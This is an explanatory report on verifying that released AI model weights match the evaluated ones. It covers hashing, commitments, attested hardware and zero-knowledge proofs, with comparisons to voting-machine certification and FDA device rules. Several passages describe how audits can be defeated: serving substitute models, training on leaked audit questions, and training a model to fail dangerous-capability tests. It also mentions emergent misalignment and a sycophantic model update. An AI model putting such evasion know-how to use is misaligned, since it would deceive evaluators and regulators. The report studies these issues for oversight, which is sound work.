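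Within one kind of update, the size of the change predicts its effect on behaviour much better. Kaya multiplied the rounding error by several factors, from −1 to 2, and behaviour changed almost linearly. For each full unit of error, Qwen's harmful continuations rose by 4.6 points and Llama's compliance with jailbreaks fell by 7.2. Kutasov and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they increased their best test-like dataset from about 29 million tokens to 85 million, which cut the misalignment rate from about 3% to 1%.

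Emergent misalignment also tends to grow with the amount a model learns. Zhang and colleagues tracked training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training examples. In most of their experiments, misalignment rose as the loss fell. They tried several schedules for speeding up and slowing down training, but none produced a model that learned the risky advice equally well and stayed much better aligned.

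A developer who has measured the effect of one update can therefore make a reasonable guess about the effect of a slightly larger version of it. But the developer has to measure first. Half of Llama's rounding error had roughly half the effect, but Kaya could not have predicted from the size of the error whether Llama would become more compliant or less.

The effect of a late change also depends on the model it is applied to. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how an AI should behave, then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning. The models ended up with different values. Even an exact description of a late change, including every training example, may therefore not be enough to predict its effect on a model that nobody has tested with that change.

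## How can anyone check that the published weights are the evaluated ones?

The effects of a late change are hard to predict, so a reviewer at least needs a reliable way to detect one. An evaluator who has held the files can do this easily with standard cryptographic tools. It is much harder for an evaluator who only sent prompts to a model on the developer's server.

### Hashes and commitments

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 digits and letters. The same file always gives the same hash, and any edit gives an unrelated one. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. SHA-256 has about 10^77 possible values, and cryptographers design these functions so that nobody can feasibly construct two different files with the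 same hash. If two files have the same hash, one can treat them as identical.

A hash mismatch does not show how much has changed. Adding a blank line to a text file and completely retraining the weights both produce a new, unrelated hash.

A developer may want to fix its choice of weights weeks before it shows them to anyone. It can do this with a commitment, a published value that binds it to a file without revealing the file. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, give a common construction:

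c = Hash(m ‖ r)

Here m is the file, r is a random number that the developer keeps secret, and ‖ means joining the two end to end. The developer first publishes c, then reveals m and r on release day so that anyone can recompute c.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) requires a commitment to be hiding, so that c reveals nothing about the file, and binding, so that the developer cannot later open c with a different file. A plain hash is binding, but it hides less. If the file m were a chat template of a few lines, a competitor could guess the text, hash each guess and see which one matched. The random number makes such guessing infeasible.

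For an open-weight model, hiding matters only until release day. Binding matters for as long as anyone wants to know what the evaluators tested.

### From the tested files to the download

The following procedure is a design idea that combines existing tools. It assumes that a regulator clears models before release.

1. The developer freezes the whole release bundle and gives the evaluator a copy.
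2. The evaluator hashes each file with its own software, on the machine that runs the tests.
3. The evaluator writes a manifest, which lists the name, size and hash of every file. Hashing the manifest gives one short value for the whole bundle.
4. The evaluator and the developer both sign the manifest.
5. They lodge the manifest with the regulator and put a commitment to it in a public log.
6. The developer uploads the bundle to a hosting site but keeps it private. The regulator or the site hashes the uploaded files and compares them with the manifest.
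7. If every line matches, the site makes that exact version public, and the developer releases the signed manifest and the random number behind the commitment.
8. Anyone who downloads the model can hash the files and repeat the comparison.

The evaluator should compute the hashes itself, because a list from the developer shows only what the developer believes it sent. A manifest can reveal a model's size before its announcement, so the public log should contain only the commitment until release day.

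Step 7 must not allow the files to change between the check and publication. If the developer could still replace files in the private upload, it might fix one last mistake in the minutes before release. The hosting site can prevent this by locking the upload when the comparison begins.

None of this takes much computing. A single processor core hashing one gigabyte per second would need about 25 minutes for the 1,508 gigabytes of GLM-5.3, and several cores can share the work. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, split each large block of weights into chunks, hash the chunks in parallel on the AI chip and combine the results into one value.

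Developers can already do much of the signing with free software. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool that hashes every file in a model's folder and signs the list of hashes. The tool can use Sigstore, a public signing service. A signer logs in with an account such as a work email address, receives a certificate that is valid for a few minutes and signs with it. Sigstore then records the signature in a public log from which people cannot remove entries without being noticed. The log also provides evidence of when someone signed.

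A developer's signature shows who vouches for the files and that nobody has tampered with them since they were signed. It does not show that anyone evaluated them, because the developer can also sign an untested version. The evaluator's signature links the files to the evaluation. Luck and colleagues also note that the auditor may sign a commitment to the model.

Hosting sites also publish hashes. Hugging Face displays a SHA-256 hash for each large file and gives every version of a model's folder its own identifier. These hashes help people detect a damaged download. But the site computes them from whatever the developer uploaded, so they match the download even if the developer uploaded the wrong checkpoint. A developer can also replace a file weeks after release under the same model name. Users can get the cleared version by requesting it by its identifier instead of taking the latest one.

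The comparison in step 6 needs to happen before the files go public. If a regulator first compares them a day later, it can fine the company or order it to publish a correction, but it cannot retrieve the copies people have already downloaded. A later check is still useful as a deterrent, and it lets outsiders catch a regulator's mistake. It also requires no cooperation from the company if the manifest is public.

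### Four versions in June

In the invented example from the first section, the company fine-tunes the cleared version A to make B, quantises B to make C, and on 15 June publishes D, which has a corrected chat template. Each distinct hash has its own label in the table.

| Version | Hash of the weights | Hash of the chat template | Hash of the manifest | Matches the cleared manifest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
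| A | w1 | t1 | m1 | Yes |
| B | w2 | t1 | m2 | No |
| C | w3 | t1 | m3 | No |
| D | w3 | t2 | m4 | No |

A comparison on 14 June would stop the release of D. It would also have stopped B, C, and a version of A with only a spelling mistake corrected in the configuration file. The check treats all these mismatches alike and doesn't determine whether any of them matters.

The manifest at least narrows the search. Its individual lines show that B differs from A only in the weights and that D differs from C only in the template. A hash of the weights alone would miss the template change.

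File hashes can differ even when the weights are identical. Developers usually split a large model's weights over dozens of files, and splitting the same weights differently changes the hash of every file. A developer can avoid this false alarm by also recording a hash of the weights themselves, computed in a fixed order, which stays the same however the weights are split.

### Repeatable conversions

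Quantisation needs a different remedy because it changes the numbers. The developer can commit to the source weights and the complete recipe for converting them: the program, its version, its settings and any sample data it uses. The evaluator then runs the recipe on the source weights. If the output has the hash w3, the evaluator knows that C came from B by this conversion alone.

With simple rounding, two people who follow the same procedure will get identical files. More elaborate methods adjust the rounding by running sample text through the model, and the results can differ slightly between chips or software versions. The evaluator can prevent this by specifying the hardware and software to use, or it can convert the weights itself and have the developer publish that copy.

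A public, repeatable recipe would also let downloaders check whether whoever quantised a model had retrained it too. Most people who use one of GLM-5.3's many quantised variants have no easy way to tell. Even with a recipe, they would not know how the rounding had changed the model's behaviour.

In the June example, the recipe links C to B but not to the cleared version A, because there was a fine-tune between A and B. Repeating a fine-tune takes far more compute than repeating a conversion, so two papers from 2026 propose keeping records during training and repeating only small samples of the training.

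Jin and colleagues divide a fine-tuning run into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers for a few training steps. The company that runs the training commits to the numbers at the edges of each block. Later, a checker picks some blocks at random, recomputes them in protected hardware and compares the results. The company can't predict the checker's picks, so cheating in many blocks is risky.

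In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record a short fingerprint of the weights at every step, along with hashes of the training data, and replay occasional steps. A regulator could use such a record to confirm that B came from A through training on the declared refusal examples, and to check whether the developer had trained on particular test questions.

Recording added at most 19% to training time and at most 11% to memory use for a model with about 2 billion weights, but GLM-5.3 has over 370 times as many. The fast version of the system also gives weaker assurance than a hash, because it relies on an obfuscated program that Liu and Sharma assume the trainer cannot forge or modify.

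### The example of voting machines

American election officials have used a similar system for years. The Help America Vote Act of 2002 created the federal Election Assistance Commission, which certifies voting systems. Certification is voluntary for manufacturers, though some states require it. The commission's *Voting System Testing and Certification Program Manual Version 3.0* assigns most of the technical work to accredited laboratories.

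The laboratory has to make a "trusted build" of the software. Programmers write source code, and a compiler turns it into the executable code that runs on the machine. The manual's procedure ensures that the executable code really comes from the source code that the laboratory reviewed:

1. The laboratory reviews the source code and hashes every module.
2. It completely erases a computer, installs the compiler and other tools, and records a hash of this setup.
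3. It confirms that the source code and the setup have not changed, then produces the executable code and hashes that too.
4. It installs the code on the system under test before testing ends, and sends a copy to the commission's repository.

The laboratory controls the computer, though the manufacturer may watch. The manual allows no other "final" build after this one, so the manufacturer cannot substitute a slightly improved version between testing and sale. Before certification, representatives of the manufacturer and the laboratory sign a letter, under penalty of law, stating that they have completed the build and deposited the software. The certificate covers only the configurations it names, and any change the commission has not authorised voids it.

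An AI evaluator could treat quantisation in the same way, with the full-precision weights as the source code and the quantised file as the executable. The analogy fails for training, because a laboratory can easily recompile a voting program, but nobody would repeat the months of training behind a large model just to verify a file.

#### The rule for "de minimis" changes

The Election Assistance Commission also has a procedure for changes too small to justify a new certification. It used to apply the procedure mainly to hardware. In one request it lists, the manufacturer Clear Ballot asked to use a Dell R450 server in place of the older R440.

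The Election Assistance Commission's *Notice of Clarification NOC 19-01* (2019) extended the procedure to software, partly so that manufacturers could respond faster to new cybersecurity threats. The notice calls such changes "de minimis", and the later manual calls them "minor". A minor software change should affect a discrete component without changing vote counting, accuracy or the overall configuration. It must not harm qualities such as security or accessibility, and the laboratory should be able to review it in less than about 100 hours. A change does not qualify if it has "reasonable and identifiable potential" to affect the system's performance and its compliance with the federal guidelines.

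The manufacturer must explain the change to the laboratory, which decides for itself whether the change meets this definition and can order full modification testing instead. If the laboratory endorses the change as minor, the commission must still approve it in writing before the manufacturer may install it. The laboratory's submission includes new hashes for every software module that changed, so officials always have an up-to-date reference and a record of each approved minor change.

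A manufacturer that discovers a serious problem just before an election can ask for an emergency waiver. It must apply jointly with a state election official at least five days before the vote, and have the modification tested afterwards. The waiver does not count as certification.

The programme is still active, and a new edition of the Election Assistance Commission's *Voting System Test Laboratory Program Manual Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 9 March 2026. The Commission's *Testing and Certification Program Manual Version 3.1 Draft Redline* (2024) would leave the rule on minor changes essentially as it is. Applying that rule to AI models would be awkward, because a fine-tune like the one that produced B is not confined to a discrete component.

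#### How the hash checks went wrong

The procedure is sound in principle, but officials in Texas found that one manufacturer had implemented it badly. In August 2020 the state's examiner Brian Mechler was checking a voting system from Election Systems & Software (ES&S) and forgot to copy the file of trusted hashes onto his USB drive. The script printed an error about the missing file, then reported that the software matched. Mechler (2020), in *Voting System Examination of Election Systems & Software EVS 6.1.1.0*, explains that the script used a standard program that lists the differences between two files. Because the program could not open one of the files, it listed no differences, and the script treated that as a match. The scripts for several other ES&S devices had the same bug.

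Mechler also learned that ES&S staff had been running the hash checks for their customers. For the central computers that manage an election, the instructions were to create "golden" hashes right after installation and compare later hashes with those. This would detect changes made after installation, but not that the wrong software had been installed. Hurley, another Texas examiner, argued that the reference hashes should come from an independent source, such as a read-only disc from the commission.

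Appel and Greenhalgh, in *Voting Machine Hashcode Testing*, add that ES&S's sales contract voided the warranty if customers did not let the company perform the acceptance tests. They also warn that, even with better scripts, software that a hacker has corrupted can report the hash of the correct program instead of its own. They therefore want officials to audit paper ballots by hand rather than trust any check of the software.

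In Texas, election officials compare a voting machine's hash with one from the state or the commission, according to *Logic and Accuracy Testing* (2023), a set of training slides from the Texas Secretary of State. The public can inspect test materials from the day after officials confirm the results in the final canvass, according to the same office's *Mastering Hash Validation*.

People who download open weights are in a better position than these officials because they can hash the files on their own computers with any program they like, so a corrupted model cannot falsify the hash. The other mistakes could easily recur. A regulator would repeat the "golden" hash error if it took its reference hashes from the hosting site, since those hashes describe whatever the developer uploaded. It should also test its checking software on a wrong file and a missing one to make sure that both fail.

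### When the evaluator never holds the weights

An evaluator with only remote access sends prompts to the developer's server and reads the replies. The developer can supply a hash of the weights, but the evaluator cannot confirm that the server used those weights. As with voting machines, the evaluator has to rely on the system under inspection to report what it is running. Jin and colleagues point out that red-team tests cannot establish whether a server is running the expected checkpoint. A mismatch could occur without deception if an engineer switched the server to a newer checkpoint halfway through the tests.

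#### Attested hardware

One solution is to run the model inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a chip isolated from the rest of the computer, including its operating system. In a process called remote attestation, the chip hashes the software that starts there and signs the hash with a secret key, and the evaluator verifies the signature using information from the chip's manufacturer. If the attested program hashes the weights as it loads them and signs its replies, the evaluator can link each reply to a particular set of weights.

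*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies this idea to safety benchmarks. It proposes running the benchmark in trusted hardware, so that the evaluator does not see the weights and the developer does not see the questions. Both sides still have to trust the hardware's makers, and researchers have published attacks on such hardware, including BadRAM.

Computing overhead is a smaller obstacle than hardware availability. Guo and colleagues cite an overhead of about 20% on Nvidia's H100 chip, but only certain Nvidia chips support this kind of protection, and companies that use Google's, Amazon's or Huawei's AI chips would have to redesign their systems. Jin and colleagues are more pessimistic about large models because these often need more memory than a trusted environment offers. They suggest running the model on ordinary chips, recording intermediate results and later recomputing a random selection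 of small blocks in the protected part of a standard processor.

#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it computed something correctly without revealing the secret inputs. Here, the proof would show that the weights behind a given commitment produced a particular reply to a particular prompt. The evaluator can verify the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip manufacturer.

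Two groups showed in 2024 that this works for small models. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) attached a hash of the weights to each proof so anyone could see that all the results came from the same model. For a model that recognises handwritten digits, the proofs for the whole test set took up less than 100 megabytes. Language models are much more demanding because every token of a reply requires its own proof.

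In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) also proved that the committed weights came from training on a committed dataset. Proving one training step on a single image took between 47.5 and 328.3 seconds, depending on the numerical precision, while checking the proof took about a hundredth of a second. Audits cost as little as $10 for a simple recommender system and $108 for an image classifier. The method keeps the weights secret but reveals the model's architecture.

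Proofs for larger models are still impractical. Jin and colleagues report an overhead of up to 15 minutes per token for a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving a 500-token reply would take about five days on one machine, although several machines could work on different tokens in parallel. According to Guo and colleagues, existing systems also restrict the model to whole-number arithmetic. The proof then covers a rounded version of the model, which a reviewer would also have to compare with the release.

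#### Checking only some replies

Guo and colleagues reduce the cost by having the server prove only a random sample of its replies. Suppose that a server cheats on a fraction α of all requests, and that a check exposes a false reply with probability d. After N checks, the probability that the cheating has gone unnoticed is

(1 − αd)^N

If the server cheats on 10% of requests and each check catches 1% of false replies, about 3,000 checks will expose it with 95% probability. That many checks is very little work for a commercial service that handles billions of requests, and the prototype slowed the server by about 1%.

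The method is suited to catching a company that secretly runs a cheaper model to save money, which is profitable only if done often. A developer hiding a dangerous ability could need far fewer false replies. If it replaced 10 replies in a test of 10,000, α would be 0.001 instead of 0.1, and the evaluator would need about 300,000 checks, 30 times the number of replies. An evaluator should therefore choose the replies on which the clearance decision depends and demand proof of those.

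Guo and colleagues also assume that the server cannot tell the auditor from ordinary users, but before release the evaluator may be the only outside user. The developer must therefore not learn which replies the evaluator will check until the developer has sent them.

#### Replaying the test on the published weights

An open-weight release allows a simpler check. The evaluator saves its prompts, the replies and all the settings, then runs the same prompts on the published weights. If the server used those weights during the evaluation, the new replies should agree with the old ones.

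Replies from the published and evaluated models will rarely match word for word, even if the weights are identical. Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order of additions can change the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. AI chips perform many additions in parallel, and their order can vary from run to run. When two words are almost equally likely, these tiny differences can change which one the model picks. Every later word depends on that choice, so the rest of the two replies may have little in common.

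Guo and colleagues make the reference model follow the recorded reply, so a single different token choice cannot disrupt the rest of the comparison. At each position, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The checker compares the server's scores with the reference model's, then feeds the recorded token to the reference model and moves to the next position.

Over many positions, rounding noise alone produces small, stable distances between the two sets of scores. A substitute model shifts these distances systematically, and lower numerical precision spreads them out. To decide how much deviation to accept, the evaluator can first measure the normal noise by running the same weights several times on different machines.

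If the server returned only text, the evaluator can still calculate how probable each recorded word is under the published weights. If a recorded word has a probability of 49% and another word has 51%, the mismatch is not evidence that the weights differ. If the published model repeatedly gives the recorded word a probability of one in a million, the reply almost certainly came from different weights. A light fine-tune may be harder to detect because it can leave most word choices nearly unchanged, so evaluators would have to include prompts where the suspected change should affect the reply.

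To do this before publication, the developer has to deposit the weights with a regulator or let the evaluator run the replay on the developer's premises, in attested hardware if necessary. The evaluator can then confirm that the deposited weights match the test, and an ordinary hash can link those weights to the public download. Zero-knowledge proofs seem unnecessary for most open-weight releases, because they take a lot of computation to protect weights that the developer is about to publish. Luck and colleagues also note that audits of openly available models can drop the secrecy features and run more efficiently.

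### The right weights can pass a bad test

Luck and colleagues show how a developer can defeat an audit without switching models. The developer learns the test questions in advance, constructs training data around them, and trains the model honestly on that data. The model scored over 99% on the audit questions but less than 30% on new questions of the same kind. A hash check would not detect this, because the audited model and the released one are identical.

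A standard statistical comparison of the training and audit data did not expose the manipulation. Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published auditing methods and found that six were at least partly vulnerable, often because they relied on public test data.

The remedy is for the developer to commit to the weights before the evaluator draws or reveals the test questions, so that the developer can't adapt the model to them. For the same reason, an evaluator can't safely reuse a test once the developer has learned much of its content. In the June example, the company might have seen the questions for A before it trained B, so the evaluator would need new questions for B.

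Luck and colleagues tested their attack on properties such as accuracy and fairness, where the developer wants a high score. In a test for dangerous abilities, the developer would want a low score and could presumably train the model to fail questions the developer had already seen. Withholding the questions until after the commitment would help here too.

Even a fair test covers only what its designers thought to include. According to the Election Assistance Commission's manual, a certificate is a finding that a voting system met a particular set of requirements, not an endorsement or a federal warranty. A hash check would probably have confirmed that users of OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update received the same model the company had tested.

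## How does the FDA decide when a changed medical device needs new clearance?

A hash check stops every altered file, so someone has to decide which changes need a new review. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked on this problem for medical devices almost since Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments in 1976. It leaves most of these decisions to manufacturers. A manufacturer compares the changed device with the version the FDA last cleared and judges whether the difference could matter. It then either applies for new clearance or records its reasons for not applying.

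### The legal test

Most moderate-risk devices reach the American market through a 510(k), a notification named after a section of the law. The manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, and the FDA clears it. Under a regulation known as 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), the manufacturer must submit a new 510(k) before it makes either of these changes:

- a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", such as a significant change in design, material or manufacturing process
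- a major change in the intended use

The manufacturer may not sell the changed device until the FDA clears it. Because the test is whether the change "could" significantly affect safety, the agency doesn't have to show that it has hurt anyone. A significant improvement in safety counts as an effect, just as a significant deterioration does.

The FDA acknowledges in *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) that its staff and manufacturers have sometimes interpreted "could significantly affect", "major" and "significant" differently. That guidance replaced the agency's first guide to these terms, published in 1997. Its companion for software, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), uses the same threshold and includes a flowchart for applying it. Neither document is binding, and a manufacturer can use another method that satisfies the regulation.

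### The questions for software

The FDA treats a small change as a design change, whether engineers call it a bug fix, a hot fix, a patch or a tweak. The manufacturer should work through the flowchart for each type of change.

A change made solely to strengthen cybersecurity usually needs no new 510(k). In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer encrypts a device's configuration file and requires remote users to enter a passcode. The manufacturer first has to establish that the change has no other effect on the device. If it finds another effect, it goes on to the remaining questions.

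A change made solely to bring the software back to its cleared specification usually needs no submission either. The FDA gives two versions of an example in which a laboratory analyser mixes new records about its chemicals with old ones. In the first, the specification was right but a programmer made a coding error, so the manufacturer corrects the code and files a note. In the second, the specification contained a badly worded requirement, so correcting the fault changes the specification and the manufacturer has to continue to the questions about risk.

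A new 510(k) is probably necessary if a change creates or alters a hazard, the harm could be serious, and the cleared device has no effective protection against it. Serious harm means death, permanent impairment, or an injury that needs professional medical treatment. Risk normally combines the severity of a harm with its probability, but software failures are systematic, so traditional statistics cannot estimate their probability. If the manufacturer cannot estimate the overall probability of harm, the FDA wants it to judge the risk by severity alone.

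A change to a device's safety protections can also require a new 510(k), even if it looks like an improvement. In one FDA example, a manufacturer replaces an infusion pump's single alarm for a blocked line with two, so that staff can tell whether the blockage is upstream or downstream. The change needs a new 510(k) because a patient could suffer serious harm if staff resolve a blockage incorrectly. A manufacturer does not have to submit one if it only adds a redundant safeguard to one that already worked.

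The last question is whether the change could significantly affect clinical performance. The FDA gives two examples in which a manufacturer makes a laboratory analyser faster. In the first, the manufacturer gains 20% in speed by shortening a chemical reaction. This could distort the results, so the manufacturer has to seek new clearance. In the second, the manufacturer gains 5% by delivering samples to the instrument sooner. This doesn't affect the reaction, so the manufacturer only has to document the change.

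The amount of altered code is a poor guide to whether a device needs new clearance, much as the number of altered bits is a poor guide for AI models. A new company logo may require edits to many software modules without affecting any patient. But a manufacturer that rewrites a core algorithm from scratch may need a new 510(k) even if it claims the same performance.

### The surgical robot

A pair of FDA examples shows how small a difference can determine whether a changed device needs new clearance. A surgical robot has primary and secondary sensors that track the movement of its motors. If the two readings differ by more than a set amount, the software assumes that a part has failed and halts the robot. The specification limits how far the instrument's tip may move before it stops. The manufacturer adjusts the software to reduce false alarms, which distract surgeons and require them to press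 an override button to continue.

In the first version, the manufacturer lets the tip move farther before the robot stops. It analyzes the new distance and finds that it is still safe, but it must submit a new 510(k) because the old limit protected patients from serious harm and the new one is outside the cleared specification.

In the second version, the manufacturer improves how the software calculates movement, so brief disturbances no longer trigger the alarm. Because the tip still stops within the cleared distance after a real fault, the manufacturer has not weakened the protection and can move on to the question about clinical performance.

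A developer that trains an AI model to refuse fewer harmless requests is also trying to reduce false alarms. The FDA can tell its two cases apart because the robot has a written limit in millimetres or a similar unit. A reviewer could do the same for refusals only if the clearance stated how often the model must refuse particular kinds of harmful requests.

### Principles that matter most for AI

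A manufacturer that changes a device to make it significantly safer has to submit the change for new clearance, whatever its answers to the other questions. The FDA's examples include changes made to mitigate a known risk or in response to injuries. The rule can delay the changes that patients most need. The case for it is that a change that could make a device much safer could also make it much more dangerous if the manufacturer has misjudged it.

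The manufacturer first assesses the risk of a change, then runs its routine tests. If the assessment shows that the change could significantly affect safety, the manufacturer must submit it for clearance even if every test goes well. A manufacturer that decided not to submit must reconsider if a test gives an unexpected result.

Manufacturers assess simultaneous changes separately and together, and always compare the result with the most recently cleared device. Suppose each of ten updates makes a heart monitor sound its alarm a fifth of a second later. Each update looks harmless compared with the previous version, but the tenth version sounds the alarm two seconds later than the cleared one. Once the combined effect crosses the threshold for new clearance, the manufacturer has to submit a new 510(k). The submission should also describe earlier changes that did not need clearance, if they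 concern things a 510(k) would normally cover.

While a manufacturer waits for clearance of one change, it can immediately introduce other, harmless changes if they work independently of the first.

The manufacturer decides whether a change needs new clearance, writes down why, and shows the record to an FDA investigator on request. The FDA does not hear about most small changes when they happen. Separate quality rules require the manufacturer to review, approve and document design changes whether or not they need clearance. A revised version of those rules, aligned with an international standard, took effect on 2 February 2026.

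### Changes the FDA approves in advance

These principles are awkward for manufacturers that would like to keep retraining the AI in their devices. In one of the 2017 examples, a manufacturer improves the algorithm that detects dangerous heart rhythms in intensive care. The change alters how many real events the device catches and how many false alarms it gives, so it needs a new 510(k). A company that retrained such an algorithm every few months would have to submit a new 510(k) each time.

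A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the company get permission for a series of changes before making them. The FDA introduced the idea in a 2019 discussion paper. It authorised the first plans as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress later gave the plans an explicit legal basis by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section covers all types of device, including those without software. The FDA can now clear a plan together with a device, and changes consistent with the plan need no further submission.

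The current guidance for AI devices is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August 2025. Like the FDA's December 2024 version, it recommends a plan with three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce each change.
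3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will control the risks.

The FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) explains the December 2024 version. A plan should contain only changes that would otherwise need a new submission. For each change, it states the performance the modified device must reach and the methods for checking it. The impact assessment must also consider the changes together. Manufacturers can choose to submit each change separately instead of using a plan.

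Before making a change, a manufacturer checks whether the plan lists it and whether it has followed the plan's methods and met its performance targets. If so, the manufacturer makes and documents the change. If not, it goes back to the ordinary test, which usually leads to a new submission. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, warn that breaching an authorised plan can make a device adulterated or misbranded, the legal terms for products that a company may not sell.

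The plan applies only to the version of the device the FDA authorised it with. If the manufacturer makes a significant change that the plan doesn't cover, it has to submit the new version and establish the plan again. Changing the plan usually needs FDA review too. A company therefore cannot get permission for modest retraining and gradually extend it to cover a different product.

The manufacturer of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has updated its product under such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the conditions. The updated software had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease who test positive) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease who test negative). The developers used each patient's data in only one of the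 training, tuning and test sets. They also had to confirm that the update did no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients.

The plan could work because the manufacturer and the FDA had agreed on the software's purpose and how to measure its success. A developer that wanted advance permission for safety patches to an AI model would need equally specific targets.

The FDA's draft guidance *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024) also covers such plans for other devices. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* schedules the final version for that fiscal year.

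### How the system works in practice

Few manufacturers use the plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 43 (5.4%) had one. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the researchers called this a possible missed opportunity and suspected barriers that nobody has yet identified.

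Low uptake may also reflect how rarely manufacturers retrain their products. According to *AEGIS*, a paper on the governance of medical AI, manufacturers generally lock their models once they have permission to sell them. A locked model does not learn from new patient data, so a company that does not intend to retrain its model gains little from a plan.

The public records of the plans are incomplete. Dabek and colleagues looked for a list of modifications, a protocol, an impact assessment and a plan for notifying users, and found all four in 72% of cases. About one plan in ten had no reported list of modifications, so a hospital that buys a device covered by one of those plans cannot look up which changes the FDA has already permitted.

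#### Enforcement

The FDA acts against companies that go beyond their clearance. In May 2023, after an inspection, it sent a warning letter to iRhythm, which makes a wearable heart monitor called the Zio AT. The agency had cleared the monitor for patients who did not need real-time monitoring. According to the letter, iRhythm was promoting it for near real-time monitoring of high-risk patients. The FDA considered this a major change in intended use, so iRhythm should have submitted a new 510(k) first.

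The case was relatively easy to document because promotional material is public. Evidence of an unannounced change to an algorithm is mostly in the manufacturer's own files, so an investigator has to know which files to request.

The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of recalls among 950 AI devices authorised up to November 2024. Sixty of the devices accounted for 182 recall events, most commonly because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. These figures cover recalls for any reason, so they don't measure how often manufacturers wrongly decided that a change needed no clearance.

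#### Should manufacturers judge their own changes?

The obvious objection to the system is that the manufacturer has an interest in deciding that a change doesn't need a new 510(k). A new submission costs money and delays the product, while a note in the file costs almost nothing. Vague words such as "significantly" make it easier for a company to reach that decision in good faith. Outsiders cannot easily check these decisions because they can count the submissions but not the notes that stayed in a file, so nobody could study the notes as Dabek and colleagues studied the plans.

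Defenders can reply that the FDA could hardly review every bug fix. It has authorised more than 1,500 AI devices, and those are only a small part of the devices it oversees. Federal law also limits the agency to requesting the information it needs to decide a 510(k). Manufacturers must test and document changes whether or not they submit them for review, and investigators can read the documents. A company that doesn't report doubtful changes also takes a risk, since its next 510(k) may have to describe them.

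This defence is strongest for failures that people notice. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual decline in an algorithm's performance, because nobody has to report such a decline. If a change makes a device slightly worse for many patients, investigators may never examine the manufacturer's original decision. A late change to an AI model could also go unnoticed. Users would probably notice if a model flattered everyone, as they did with GPT-4o, but few would test whether a model had become better at explaining how to build a weapon.

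### Changes B, C and D under the FDA's test

In the invented June example, reviewers clear version A. The company then fine-tunes it to improve its refusals (B), quantises it (C) and corrects the chat template (D). The table shows how the FDA's questions would apply to each change if the model were a medical device.

| Question | Fine-tuning for refusals | Quantisation | Template correction |
|---|---|---|---|
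| Does it only strengthen cybersecurity? | No | No | No |
| Does it only restore the cleared specification? | No, unless A fell short of a specified refusal rate | No | Possibly |
| Could it create a serious risk or alter a protection? | Yes, refusals are a protection | Yes, at four bits | Possibly |
| Could it significantly affect performance? | Yes | Yes, at four bits | Possibly |
| Likely result for the change alone | New submission | New submission | Depends on the specification |
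| Likely result for the whole version compared with A | New submission for B | New submission for C | New submission for D |

The fine-tune is the clearest case of a change that needs a new submission. The company considered A's refusals too weak and made the fine-tune to reduce a known risk, so it has to submit. It cannot use the exception for strengthening a protection that already worked.

Quantisation is not done for safety reasons, but shifts like those Kaya measured at four bits could require a submission. Eight-bit rounding had little overall effect, so a developer might reasonably document an eight-bit conversion and continue. The developer would still have to compare C with A. That comparison includes the fine-tune, which needs review even if the conversion is harmless.

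The FDA's process is also hard to apply to quantisation. The agency expects engineers to predict from the design whether a change could be significant, then confirm the prediction with tests. It notes that unintended effects are less likely in modular software, where clear boundaries separate the parts. A model's weights have no such boundaries, so engineers have little basis for a prediction before they test. If an AI regulator applied "could significantly affect" literally, almost any change to the weights would need review, even if the test results were good. To avoid very frequent reviews, the regulator would have to rely more on test results than the FDA does.

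The template correction looks like the repair of the laboratory analyser. It restores the cleared specification if that specification required a marker at the end of the user's turn and the file omitted it. If the specification was wrong, the developer must then answer the questions about risk.

An AI model may need a closer look even when a change truly restores it to its specification. The FDA reasons that a device brought back to its cleared specification is unlikely to have become significantly less safe. But AI evaluators measure what a model does with all its faults, and correcting a template could remove a handicap like the formatting faults of OpenAI's near-final o1. The public would then get a model that matches its specification better than A did but is more dangerous than A appeared in testing.

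Under the FDA's rule on independent changes, the company might publish A with the corrected template on 15 June and submit the other changes for review. A medical manufacturer could do this safely enough because it can later replace the old version in hospitals, but the company could not replace the downloaded copies of A.

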